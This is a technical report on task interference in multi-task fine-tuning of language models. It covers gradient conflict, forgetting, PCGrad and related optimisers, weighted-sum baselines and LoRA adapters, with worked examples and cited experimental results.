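# Task interference in multi-task fine-tuning as the number of tasks grows

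## What do conflict, interference and forgetting mean when one model is tuned on many tasks?

Multi-task fine-tuning adapts one pretrained language model to several jobs. Pretraining trains a model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired work, such as summarising conversations or answering questions from a help page. An organisation can fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each job, or one copy for all of them. Using one copy takes less storage and doesn't require a router to send each request to the right model.

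The drawback of tuning one model on many tasks is that the tasks all share the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and may compete for them. This concern grows with the number of tasks, K. But a model that learns its tasks one after another tends to forget the early ones, so keeping a task in the training mixture protects it.

### Fine-tuning, the gradient and LoRA

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on the examples in that step. Fine-tuning repeats this step many times. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so GPT-3 would need a new set of 175 billion numbers for each task.

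*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of parameters trained in fine-tuning. It freezes a large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has d₂ rows and d₁ columns, then B is d₂ × r and A is r × d₁, where the rank r is small. The correction therefore has at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model.

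B and A, together usually called an adapter, hold r(d₁ + d₂) trainable numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss while training 3.1 to 12.6% of the parameters. Each of those runs used a single dataset, though, so the result may not hold when K tasks share one adapter.

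### Three routes to one model with three tasks

A support desk might want one model to label each customer's request, answer questions from help articles and summarise the conversation. There are three common ways to build such a model.

In joint training, the desk shuffles the examples of all three tasks, and each step follows a mixture of the three tasks' gradients. In sequential training, the model learns to label intents, then to answer questions, then to summarise, without seeing the earlier tasks' data again. In merging, the desk trains three separate models or adapters from the same starting point, then combines their weights, most simply by averaging them.

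Joint training, sequential training and merging all produce a single model with K = 3, and people call the losses in each "interference", but the losses arise differently. In joint training, all the tasks affect the parameter updates at the same time, and the result is a compromise between them. In sequential training, the model trains on the later task alone, and nothing in that task's data preserves what it learned from the earlier one. In merging, the models are trained separately, so any losses arise when their weights are combined.

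The support desk example simplifies a real comparison. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained more than 200 models on customer-support tasks by all three routes under one protocol, which is rare. This report uses their results below.

### Conflict belongs to a step, interference to a result

Two tasks' gradients conflict when they point away from one another, meaning their inner product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent condition that the cosine of the angle between them is negative.

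In a toy model with two parameters, suppose task 1 has the gradient (3, 1) and task 2 has (−1, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the tasks conflict, and a small step for task 1 alone makes task 2 slightly worse. Joint training uses the average gradient, (1, 1.5). Its inner products with the two task gradients are 4.5 and 2, both positive, so a small enough joint step lowers both losses despite the conflict.

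Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss surface curves so sharply that the slopes at the start of a step are a poor guide to those at its end.

Interference is measured by comparing finished models. It is the score of a model fine-tuned on one task alone (the single-task baseline) minus the score on that task of a model trained jointly on several. If the joint model does better, the difference is negative and is called positive transfer.

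Not everyone distinguishes conflict from interference. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-task interference as conflicting gradients over shared parameters that degrade each task. This definition assumes a cause that may be right in some cases but isn't safe to assume in general. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer, and transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

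### Incompatible tasks and overwritten tasks

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, drew the line between interference and forgetting that the rest of the subject depends on. Tasks interfere when they are incompatible within the same model. A task is forgotten when a later one overwrites it, even if the two could have lived together perfectly well. Their example is driving. Learning to drive on the right while also learning to drive on the left is hard because of what the two tasks are. Someone who learns to drive and then doesn't do it for years has another problem. (They also call mutual help between tasks "constructive interference"; here that is positive transfer.)

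They tested the difference on three tasks in DMLab, which provides simulated 3D environments, and gave each task the same total amount of experience under every training method. On the exploration task, the score was 29.24 with a separate network per task, 32.35 with simultaneous training and 17.99 with sequential training. On a puzzle with keys and doors, the scores were 19.91, 20.56 and 10.87. So the tasks were compatible and, if anything, helped each other slightly, but sequential training still lowered the scores by nearly half compared with simultaneous training.

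These scores average the reward over all of training, and the tasks were trained in a repeating cycle, so the scores also reflect how fast each network learned. The experiment used reinforcement learning on three fairly similar tasks, which is weak evidence for Rolnick and colleagues' further claim that forgetting is "ubiquitous".

### Two things a model can lose

In language models, "forgetting" can mean losing the ability to do a task learned in earlier fine-tuning, as when the support desk's model no longer labels intents after it has learned to summarise. It can also mean losing general abilities that the model gained in pretraining.

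Laskar and colleagues' data include a clear example of the second loss. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores 49.0 on their question-answering task without fine-tuning and 18.1 after fine-tuning on chatbot responses alone. Since the model had not been fine-tuned on any earlier task, the ability it lost came from the base model.

Researchers measure this second loss against the base model, and the result depends heavily on the measure they choose. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any harmful drift from the base model's behaviour. In its experiments, one 80-billion-parameter model tuned on legal data gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness.

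Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compares the tuned model's predictions directly with the base model's because accuracy can hide changes in the answers. In one test on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the base model just 67.2% of the time and got different questions right.

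A lower score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with an artificial grammar in which behaviour was suppressed quickly, while the internal representations behind it decayed much more slowly. In this report, forgetting means a drop in measured performance, whether or not the underlying information is lost.

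Joint training keeps all K tasks in the data, so no later task can overwrite them. It does not protect other abilities, such as multilingual ability, unless a task in the mixture exercises them.

### Two costs on one scale

For the K fine-tuned tasks there is a simple way to put interference and the cost of sequential training side by side. Take one task and three scores on the same test. S is the score after training on that task alone, J the score after joint training on all K tasks, and Q the final score after training on the K tasks in sequence. Then

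S − Q = (S − J) + (J − Q).

The first term, S − J, is interference, and the second, J − Q, is the further drop in score from training in sequence. With S = 80, J = 76 and Q = 60, the sequential model scores 20 points below the specialist, with 4 points from interference and 16 from training in sequence. The identity holds for any value of J, so the split is useful only if the three runs use the same base model and comparable data and training.

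We can do the calculation on real tasks using Laskar and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-8B. The sequential model learned the tasks in the order of the rows.

| Task | S | J | Q | S − J | J − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 99.5 | 97.7 | 25.9 | 1.8 | 71.8 |
| Question answering | 39.6 | 39.8 | 21.0 | −0.2 | 18.8 |
| Dialogue summarisation | 53.0 | 52.6 | 48.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
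| Chatbot response | 42.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Interference is close to zero, while the loss from training on the tasks in sequence is very large for the first task and shrinks to zero for the last. This loss depends heavily on a task's position. When the researchers reversed the order, intent classification came last and scored 98.9, while chatbot response, now first, fell to 27.4. The first row shows exact matches and the others show word overlap with a reference answer, so scores can't be compared across rows. Gaps of a few tenths are probably noise.

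The low interference in the question-answering row is also less impressive than it looks, because it is measured against a poor baseline. The single-task model scored 39.6, below the 49.0 of the base model without fine-tuning, presumably because the task had only 200 training examples, written in a different style from the test.

The second term, J − Q, is not the usual forgetting measure. That measure takes the score just after the model has learned a task, call it P, and subtracts the final score: P − Q. The two are related by

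J − Q = (J − P) + (P − Q).

In the worked example, suppose the model scored P = 78 right after learning the task. Forgetting is then 18 points, which is more than the 16-point gap between the joint model and the final sequential model, because the sequential model had briefly been 2 points better than the joint one. If P was 70, forgetting accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the other 6 arise because the model never learned the task as well as the joint model did. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call this failure intransigence, although they train their joint reference model only on the tasks seen so far, not all K.

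They also change the forgetting measure slightly, replacing P with the task's best earlier score. If a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, forgetting is then 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5) instead of 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5).

Measuring only forgetting can miss the entire loss on the last task trained. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on general chat. The final chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained on chat alone, but the forgetting score for chat is zero by definition because no training followed it. In the opposite order, the gap on mathematics was 1.3 points.

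### The conjecture, and what "adding a task" means

The conjecture to examine is that raising K in one joint mixture increases the first term and reduces the second.

Suppose the support desk will eventually need ten tasks. If it trains three jointly and adds the other seven one at a time, the first three can be overwritten seven times. If it trains all ten jointly, there is no sequence, so Q equals J and the second term is zero. This half of the conjecture is therefore nearly true by definition for tasks inside the mixture. Whether a broader mixture also protects general abilities, or tasks learned later, is an open empirical question.

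The other half is entirely empirical. The table above is weak evidence against it, since there is hardly any interference at K = 4, but one value of K can't show whether interference grows with K.

Any test of the conjecture has to specify how much training each task gets as K rises. Under a fixed total budget, each task's share shrinks. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026), every run uses 6,000 examples split equally among its tasks, so a task trained alone gets 6,000 and each of six tasks gets 1,000. The uniform baseline in *ADAPT* (2025) divides a fixed token budget the same way, so each of 20 task types gets about a twentieth.

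Under a fixed per-task budget, each task keeps its own data, so the total grows as tasks are added. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model fine-tuned on 5, 10 and then 19 tasks, with six passes over the data each time. Laskar and colleagues also use a fixed per-task budget, since their four specialist runs together process as many examples as their one joint run.

A fixed total budget suits a team with a cap on computing time, while a fixed per-task budget makes sense for one that already has ten datasets and wants to use them all. But both budgets also introduce effects other than interference. With the per-task budget, a larger K means more training steps, and Kalajdzievski found that drift from the base model grows with the number of steps. The longer training may therefore harm general abilities even if the tasks don't interfere with each other.

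When the total number of training examples is fixed, a task can lose points merely because it has fewer examples, so the size of the apparent interference depends on the baseline. Suppose one specialist trained on 6,000 examples of a task scores 80, and another trained on 2,000 scores 77. A joint model trained on 6,000 examples, 2,000 of them from that task, scores 76. The joint model is 4 points below the first specialist but only 1 point below the second, which saw the same amount of data for the task.

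## When do two tasks' gradients conflict, and does the conflict lower final performance?

Over one small step, the effect of one task on another follows directly from their gradients. Let θ be the shared parameters, Lᵢ the loss on task i and gᵢ the gradient of that loss. A step of size η on task j alone moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηgⱼ. Over such a short distance the loss surface is close to a sloping plane, so

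Lᵢ(θ − ηgⱼ) ≈ Lᵢ(θ) − η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩,

where ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. The approximation ignores curvature, and its error shrinks with η². If the inner product is negative, a small enough step for task j raises the loss on task i.

That is a step of sequential training, since task j trains by itself. In joint training the step follows the sum of all K gradients, and task i's own gradient is one of them:

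change in Lᵢ ≈ −η(‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩).

The squared length ‖gᵢ‖² always works in task i's favour. The other tasks raise its loss only if their inner products with gᵢ add up to less than −‖gᵢ‖². (Whether that total gets worse as K grows depends partly on how much capacity the tasks have to share.)

With two tasks, the condition for harm to task i becomes cos φ < −‖gᵢ‖/‖gⱼ‖, where φ is the angle between the gradients. A cosine can't fall below −1, so only the task with the shorter gradient can be harmed. Harm therefore depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), which compares supervised with reinforcement fine-tuning, uses the inner product as the measure of practical interference and the cosine as a supplement.

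### A harmless conflict and a harmful one

If two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −0.5, so the tasks conflict. The sum of the gradients is (0.5, 1), and its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 0.5 and 0.75. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the joint step therefore lowers task 1's loss by about 0.005 and task 2's by about 0.0075. A step on task 1 alone would lower its loss by about 0.01, so the conflict slows task 1's progress but doesn't reverse it.

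If task 2's gradient is instead (−3, 1), its inner product with g₁ is −3. The sum of the gradients is (−2, 1), which has inner products of −2 with g₁ and 7 with g₂. The same small step raises task 1's loss by about 0.02 and lowers task 2's by about 0.07. The total loss still falls, but following the summed gradient does not guarantee that each task's loss will fall.

### Projecting the conflict away

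Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", for cases like this. On the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1) it works as follows:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately and take the inner product. If it is zero or positive, change nothing.
2. Here it is −3, so subtract from g₁ its component along g₂: g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩/‖g₂‖²)g₂. This gives (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), which is at right angles to g₂.
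3. Do the same for g₂, using the original g₁. This gives (−3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).
4. Add the two results and step along (0.1, 1.3).

The inner products with the original gradients are now 0.1 and 1, so both losses fall, but Task 2's loss falls at a seventh of its earlier rate.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this order matters a lot in practice, and takes this as a hint that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. It also objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step.

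The theory behind PCGrad mostly covers two tasks. Yu and colleagues proved that if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the total loss or stalls where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They also proved that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one plain step when the gradients conflict enough, their lengths differ enough, the curvature is high and the step is large. They expect conflict to do harm under the first three of these conditions. The example helps explain why the step must be large. To first order, the plain sum lowers the total loss by 5η and PCGrad by only 1.1η, so PCGrad does better only when curvature makes the plain step overshoot.

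The experiments looked very good. All used joint training, with K from 3 to 50:

- On 20 image-classification tasks from the CIFAR-100 dataset, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy against 67.7% for independent training.
- On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, it had an average error of 8.69%, against 8.95% for an earlier multi-objective method.
- On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it solved all of 10 tasks and about 70% of 50, while a single policy trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half in either set.

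Training a separate policy for each Meta-World task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but it needed about 2 million more samples on the 10-task benchmark and 15 million more on the 50-task benchmark.

### Every method chooses weights

PCGrad belongs to one of several families of methods that appeared between about 2012 and 2022. Multi-objective descent looks for a direction that improves every task at once. Its best-known form, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), takes the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, with non-negative weights, and stops when no direction improves every task. Conflict-averse descent (CAGrad) stays near the average gradient while trying to improve the worst-off task as much as possible. Nash-MTL computes the update using the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, with the tasks as the players. Loss-weighting methods keep each task's gradient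 direction but adjust how much the task counts, for example so that all tasks learn at a similar rate.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that a PCGrad step is equivalent to reweighting each task's loss at that step. In the example the weights are 4 and 1.3, since 4 × (1, 0) + 1.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 1.3). One could also use fixed weights. The table compares the options on the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1); a negative number in the last two columns means the loss rises.

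| Update | Weights on tasks 1 and 2 | Fall in L₁, per unit of η | Fall in L₂, per unit of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | −2 | 7 |
| PCGrad | 4 and 1.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| MGDA | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fixed weights | 3.2 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Any weight ratio between 3 and 3⅓ helps both tasks here. The gradients change during training, so a ratio that suits this step may not suit the next. The argument for PCGrad and similar methods is that they can adapt to these changes. But if the useful ratio changes little, a fixed pair of weights would work as well without computing K separate gradients.

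### The case for a well-tuned weighted sum

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found roughly this in models that translated English into two languages at once, pairing French with Chinese, German or Romanian. It used small models, with 120 million parameters, to make interference worse and so favour the special optimization methods.

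For each pair they trained 54 models, combining nine values of French's share of the data, from 10% to 90%, with six learning rates. The best of these form a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one task without doing worse on the other. They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, using the same batch size and number of steps.

When French was paired with Chinese or German, every special method matched but did not beat the trade-offs achieved by a weighted sum of the task losses. Most of the weights that these methods implicitly used barely changed during training.

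The special methods did worse when French was paired with Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples to French's 41 million. A suitable sampling ratio gave the best test loss on both languages at once, while the special methods ended up weighting the two languages almost equally and generalised significantly worse.

Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. Xin and colleagues showed that a model four times as deep, trained on a plain weighted sum of the task losses, ran at about the same speed as the base model with per-task gradients, and the extra depth improved performance on both languages.

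Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. They collected the published errors for CelebA's 40 tasks and found that the plain weighted sum ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% across earlier studies, and PCGrad from 8.69% to 10.01%. Because the same method's error varied by more than a point between studies, a gap of a few tenths of a point between methods is weak evidence that one is better. In their own runs, with much more tuning, the weighted sum had a test error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%. They also found that a coarse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. The usual check, repeating a run with new seeds, would miss the variation caused by the learning rate grid.

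Kurin and colleagues went further and didn't tune the weights at all. They added up the losses and used ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No special optimiser consistently beat this sum on two image benchmarks with 2 tasks each, on CelebA with 40, or on Meta-World with 10 and 50. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50 Meta-World tasks, but the difference wasn't significant. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long per epoch as the sum on CelebA, and a run on the 50 Meta-World tasks took more than a week, compared with 15 hours for the sum.

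Their explanation is that the special methods act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. MGDA, for instance, can stop at points where the total loss could still fall. On CelebA without regularisation, training on the plain sum of the losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum. So the problem there was overfitting, not conflicting gradients that stopped the network from learning the tasks.

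Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, repeated the comparison over several model sizes. On DomainNet, where a model classifies images from six styles such as photographs and sketches, a small network scored 46.8% with equal weights, 48.0% with tuned weights, and 42.8% with either PCGrad or CAGrad. The comparison is a bit unfair to PCGrad and CAGrad, which were designed for several tasks on the same images rather than one task on six kinds of image. On CelebA, grouped into 8 tasks, the differences were too small to guide the choice of optimiser: a six-layer network scored 91.28% with tuned weights, 91.27% with CAGrad, 91.23% with equal weights and 91.18% with PCGrad.

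The critics disagree about how to weight losses. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient even where one task's loss was ten times another's, but on the same street-scene benchmark, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. None of the three studies fine-tuned a large language model, but together they cover K from 2 to 50, two kinds of learning, and both images and text, and they found no consistent advantage for the special methods. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still cites the criticism as an unresolved objection to methods that edit or combine gradients.

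### Where a weighted sum can fail

The defenders' best reply is that minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can miss useful trade-offs between tasks. Suppose the only available models have losses on two tasks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). No model beats another on both tasks, so all three are on the Pareto front, and many people would want the balanced one. With weights w and 1 − w, the three weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) had already cited this limitation, which arises where the front is non-convex, as a reason to look for other methods.

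Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that such dents are to be expected in linear networks with a shared layer of width q and a separate output for each of K tasks, when q is smaller than K. If q is at least K, every task can reach its own best loss at the same time, and any positive weights achieve this. If q is smaller, the tasks compete. For q = 1 and q = K − 1, Hu and colleagues found exact conditions under which weighted sums reach the whole front, and these rarely hold. For q = 1, with task solutions drawn at random, the probability that the condition holds shrinks very quickly as tasks are added, as 2 to the power −O(K²).

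They tested it on three prediction tasks from a robotics dataset, with q = 1. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the resulting models clustered near the corners of the front, where one or two tasks do well. MGDA and a variant of it found balanced models in the middle that none of the weightings reached.

This proves that a weighted sum isn't always enough, but not that it fails for real networks, since the theory covers only linear models at two extreme widths. Hu and colleagues say that they don't aim to refute Xin's experiments, which they call highly valuable. Royer and colleagues acknowledge the same geometric limit but report that they didn't run into it in practice.

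Nine mixing ratios cover two tasks well, but the number of weight combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Royer and colleagues avoided searching them all by training 12 models in parallel and regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best, which worked for six domains and eight groups of attributes. For dozens of fine-tuning tasks on a large model, a method that sets its own weights might still save money, even if it can't outperform the best fixed weights.

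### Gradient surgery inside a LoRA adapter

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) brought the debate back to language models with Ortho-LoRA, a version of PCGrad for a shared LoRA adapter. In *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, they argue that an adapter's low rank leaves less room for tasks' updates to stay separate, so their gradients conflict more often than in full fine-tuning.

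Ortho-LoRA applies the PCGrad rule separately to the adapter's two matrices, A and B, because the inner product over the whole adapter is the sum of the inner products for A and for B. If those are +3 and −2, the total is +1, and ordinary PCGrad leaves all the gradients unchanged. Ortho-LoRA leaves only the gradients for A unchanged, so the tasks can still share the way the adapter reads the input, and projects the gradients for B, which produces the output. *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (2026) also defines conflict on the gradients for B. With Ortho-LoRA, the tasks can therefore be weighted differently in A and B in the same step, which a single weighted sum of losses can't do.

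The test was small, with K = 3 and RoBERTa-base, a language model of 125 million parameters. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrased questions and classifying sentiment. With rank 8, separate adapters averaged 89.9, one jointly trained adapter 88.4 and Ortho-LoRA 89.6. The interference was therefore 1.5 points, and Ortho-LoRA recovered 1.2 of them, or 80%. (The paper's abstract says 95%, which its own results table doesn't support.)

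| Rank | Joint LoRA | Ortho-LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 0.7 |

The gain shrinks as the rank rises, which is consistent with a bottleneck. Raising the joint adapter's rank from 8 to 32 without surgery also closes part of the gap, adding 0.8 points. But a rank-32 adapter has more parameters than three separate rank-8 adapters, which score higher. Yang and colleagues' method is therefore useful when storage is limited, though it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary joint training.

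The paper lacks the comparison that the 2022 critics asked for. Its baselines are separate adapters and a joint adapter trained on the sum of the losses. It doesn't test a sum with tuned weights, or ordinary PCGrad over the whole adapter, which would show whether treating A and B separately helps. It reports one learning rate and no spread over random seeds. The gain of 1.2 points is about the size of the differences that tuning alone produced on CelebA, so the result is promising but doesn't yet answer the criticism.

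### Conflict and final scores in the same model

Most papers that measure conflict don't also report single-task scores. Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, report both for two tasks. They worked with JanusPro, which answers questions about images and generates images from text.

During joint training, the gradients for image generation and image understanding had an average cosine of −0.13. To test the first-order formula, the researchers took a step on image generation alone and measured the change in the image understanding loss. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.84, so the formula works well for one small step in a real network.

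They also split each task's gradient into contributions from individual tokens, the units of text or image that the model predicts. About 68% of the token pairs conflicted and 32% agreed. The tasks both helped and hurt each other, but the overall cosine measures only the net effect.

The final scores were lower with joint training on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Skill | Single-task | Joint | Relative change |
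|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Understanding | 86.90 | 86.20 | −0.8% |
| MM-Vet | Understanding | 42.02 | 39.80 | −5.3% |
| MMMU | Understanding | 38.48 | 36.30 | −5.7% |
| GenEval | Generation | 0.74 | 0.73 | −1.4% |
| DPG-Bench | Generation | 83.41 | 82.63 | −0.9% |

This doesn't establish that conflict causes interference. The test of the formula used a step on generation alone, as in sequential training. In a joint step, a cosine of −0.13 raises one task's loss only if the other task's gradient is more than about 7.5 times as long. With gradients of similar length, both tasks would still improve.

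The baseline is also odd, because the joint scores on POPE, MM-Vet, MMMU and GenEval are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for JanusPro itself. If the "joint" model is just the released one, some of the gap may come from the extra training that only the single-task models received. Zhang and Tang say that the small differences on POPE and GenEval don't establish a significant loss. The study also covers only one pair of tasks, so it can't test whether more conflict goes with more interference.

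### How well does conflict predict the finished model?

Gradient conflict between individual batches is mostly noise, so it is an unreliable basis for prediction. *MorphAct* (2026) compared gradients for 65 robot tasks at one fixed point in training. Gradients from batches of different tasks had a negative cosine about 48% of the time, but gradients from two batches of the same task also did so 39% of the time in one part of the model and 43% in another. A method that corrects every negative cosine will therefore often be responding to variation that also occurs within a single task. The harm from conflict was also tiny. The largest increase in one task's loss after a single step on another was 0.80%.

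Averaging a task's gradient over more examples makes the estimate more reliable. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses gradient cosines to decide which datasets to train together. On 100 vision-and-language tasks, each task's gradient from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.85 with its gradient from 1,000, and larger samples brought diminishing returns.

Even a stable cosine similarity between gradients may reflect differences in the data instead of the tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), gradient similarity closely tracked the relations between drug side-effect tasks (r = 0.94) when every task had labels for the same molecules. The correlation weakened steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules. Fine-tuning tasks such as summarising and labelling intents usually have different inputs, so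 they resemble the tasks with separate molecules.

Tasks can also interfere when their gradients barely conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found negative transfer between predicting electrical resistivity and hardness, although the average cosine between their gradients was −0.0002. The paper describes this as slight conflict, but with a spread of 0.028 it is indistinguishable from zero. The balance of data seems a more likely cause. The fit for hardness (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.866 with 5,000 resistivity examples to 0.756 with 25,000.

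Royer and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better in joint training relative to their single-task baselines, but size had little effect on the share of conflicting gradients. Learning rate and batch size changed that share much more. Conflict often increased late in training while the loss kept falling. Still, very high conflict went with poor models, and DomainNet's set of quick drawings stood out for both its conflict and its poor joint results.

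The most direct test is in Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*. They picked three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each one jointly with different random sets of other tasks, for K = 2, 5, 10 and 20. This varied the amount of gradient conflict while keeping the target task fixed. At each epoch they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the joint gradient, averaged over 200 batches to reduce noise.

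More gradient conflict was associated with a worse path through training, including a sharper loss surface around the model and more disagreement among the gradients of individual examples. But conflict had almost no correlation with final test accuracy on the target task. When the target task was classifying fish, the companion tasks that caused the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

One possible reason, from the same study, is that across several benchmarks the gap in test performance between joint and single-task models opened early in training, when both still had a high training loss. Even at the same training loss, one model generalised better. Gradient conflict concerns how fast the training loss falls, so it does little to explain such a gap. In joint training on all 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, the fruits and vegetables task lost 8.8 points and the large herbivores task gained 3.9,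 yet for both tasks the joint model ended in a sharper region of the loss surface than the single-task model.

Removing conflict doesn't reliably improve performance. Jeong and Yoon (2025) report in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* that giving each task its own copy of the most conflicting layers made transformers overfit, though they still regard conflict as a cause of negative transfer.

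So a negative inner product predicts the effect of the next small step well, but it is a poor guide to S − J, the interference left in the finished model. Mueller's experiment used image classifiers, and a similar test on language models, with many sets of fine-tuning tasks and a single-task baseline for each task, could give a different result. Until someone runs that test, very high and persistent conflict is a reason to check a pair of tasks, which has to be done by comparing final scores.

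## Why can each added task leave less capacity for the others?

Adding a task to a joint mixture creates new pairs of gradients that might conflict. It also leaves each existing task a smaller share of every training step and less of the model's limited capacity for features. Longer training can make up for the smaller share, but a shortage of capacity can last however long the model trains.

### Averaging K gradients

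To leave differences in length aside, scale each task's gradient to length 1 and call it uᵢ. Suppose each joint step follows the mean of these unit gradients, ū = (u₁ + … + u_K)/K. For a small step, the fall in task i's loss is proportional to ⟨uᵢ, ū⟩, the task's alignment with the mean. That product contains K terms, each divided by K: the task's inner product with itself, which is 1, and its cosines with the other K − 1 tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the alignment is

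(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K,

where ρ is the mean cosine over all pairs of tasks. A task training alone has an alignment of 1.

| K | Pairs of tasks | Average alignment, ρ = 0 | Average alignment, ρ = 0.1 | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.325 | −0.333 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.0625 | 0.156 | −0.067 |

If the tasks are unrelated (ρ = 0), the alignment falls as 1/K. With slight agreement (ρ = 0.1), it is more than twice as large at K = 16 and levels off near 0.1 as K grows further.

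The last column follows from the same formula. The average alignment equals the squared length of ū, which can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below −1/(K − 1). As K grows, the number of pairs grows as K(K − 1)/2, but the mean cosine across them can't stay strongly negative, even though individual pairs can. For example, if 16 tasks form two groups of eight that pull in exactly opposite directions, 64 pairs have a cosine of −1 and the other 56 have a cosine of 1. The mean is −0.067, the lowest possible value for 16 tasks. At that value ū is zero and joint training stalls.

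*RotoGrad* (2021) proves that, with K tasks, a small enough step along the sum of the unit gradients lowers every task's loss if the cosine similarity between every pair of task gradients is above −1/(K − 1). Two tasks fail this condition only when their gradients are exactly opposite. With 16 tasks, the threshold is about −0.07, so a single pair at −0.1 removes the guarantee, although every task may still improve.

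Adding tasks can also harm a minority task even when the average conflict is low. Suppose 15 tasks share the same gradient direction and the sixteenth has a cosine of −0.5 with it. The mean pairwise cosine is 0.81, but the sixteenth task has an alignment of (1 − 7.5)/16 = −0.41, so each step raises its loss. If it were trained with only one of the others, its alignment would be +0.25.

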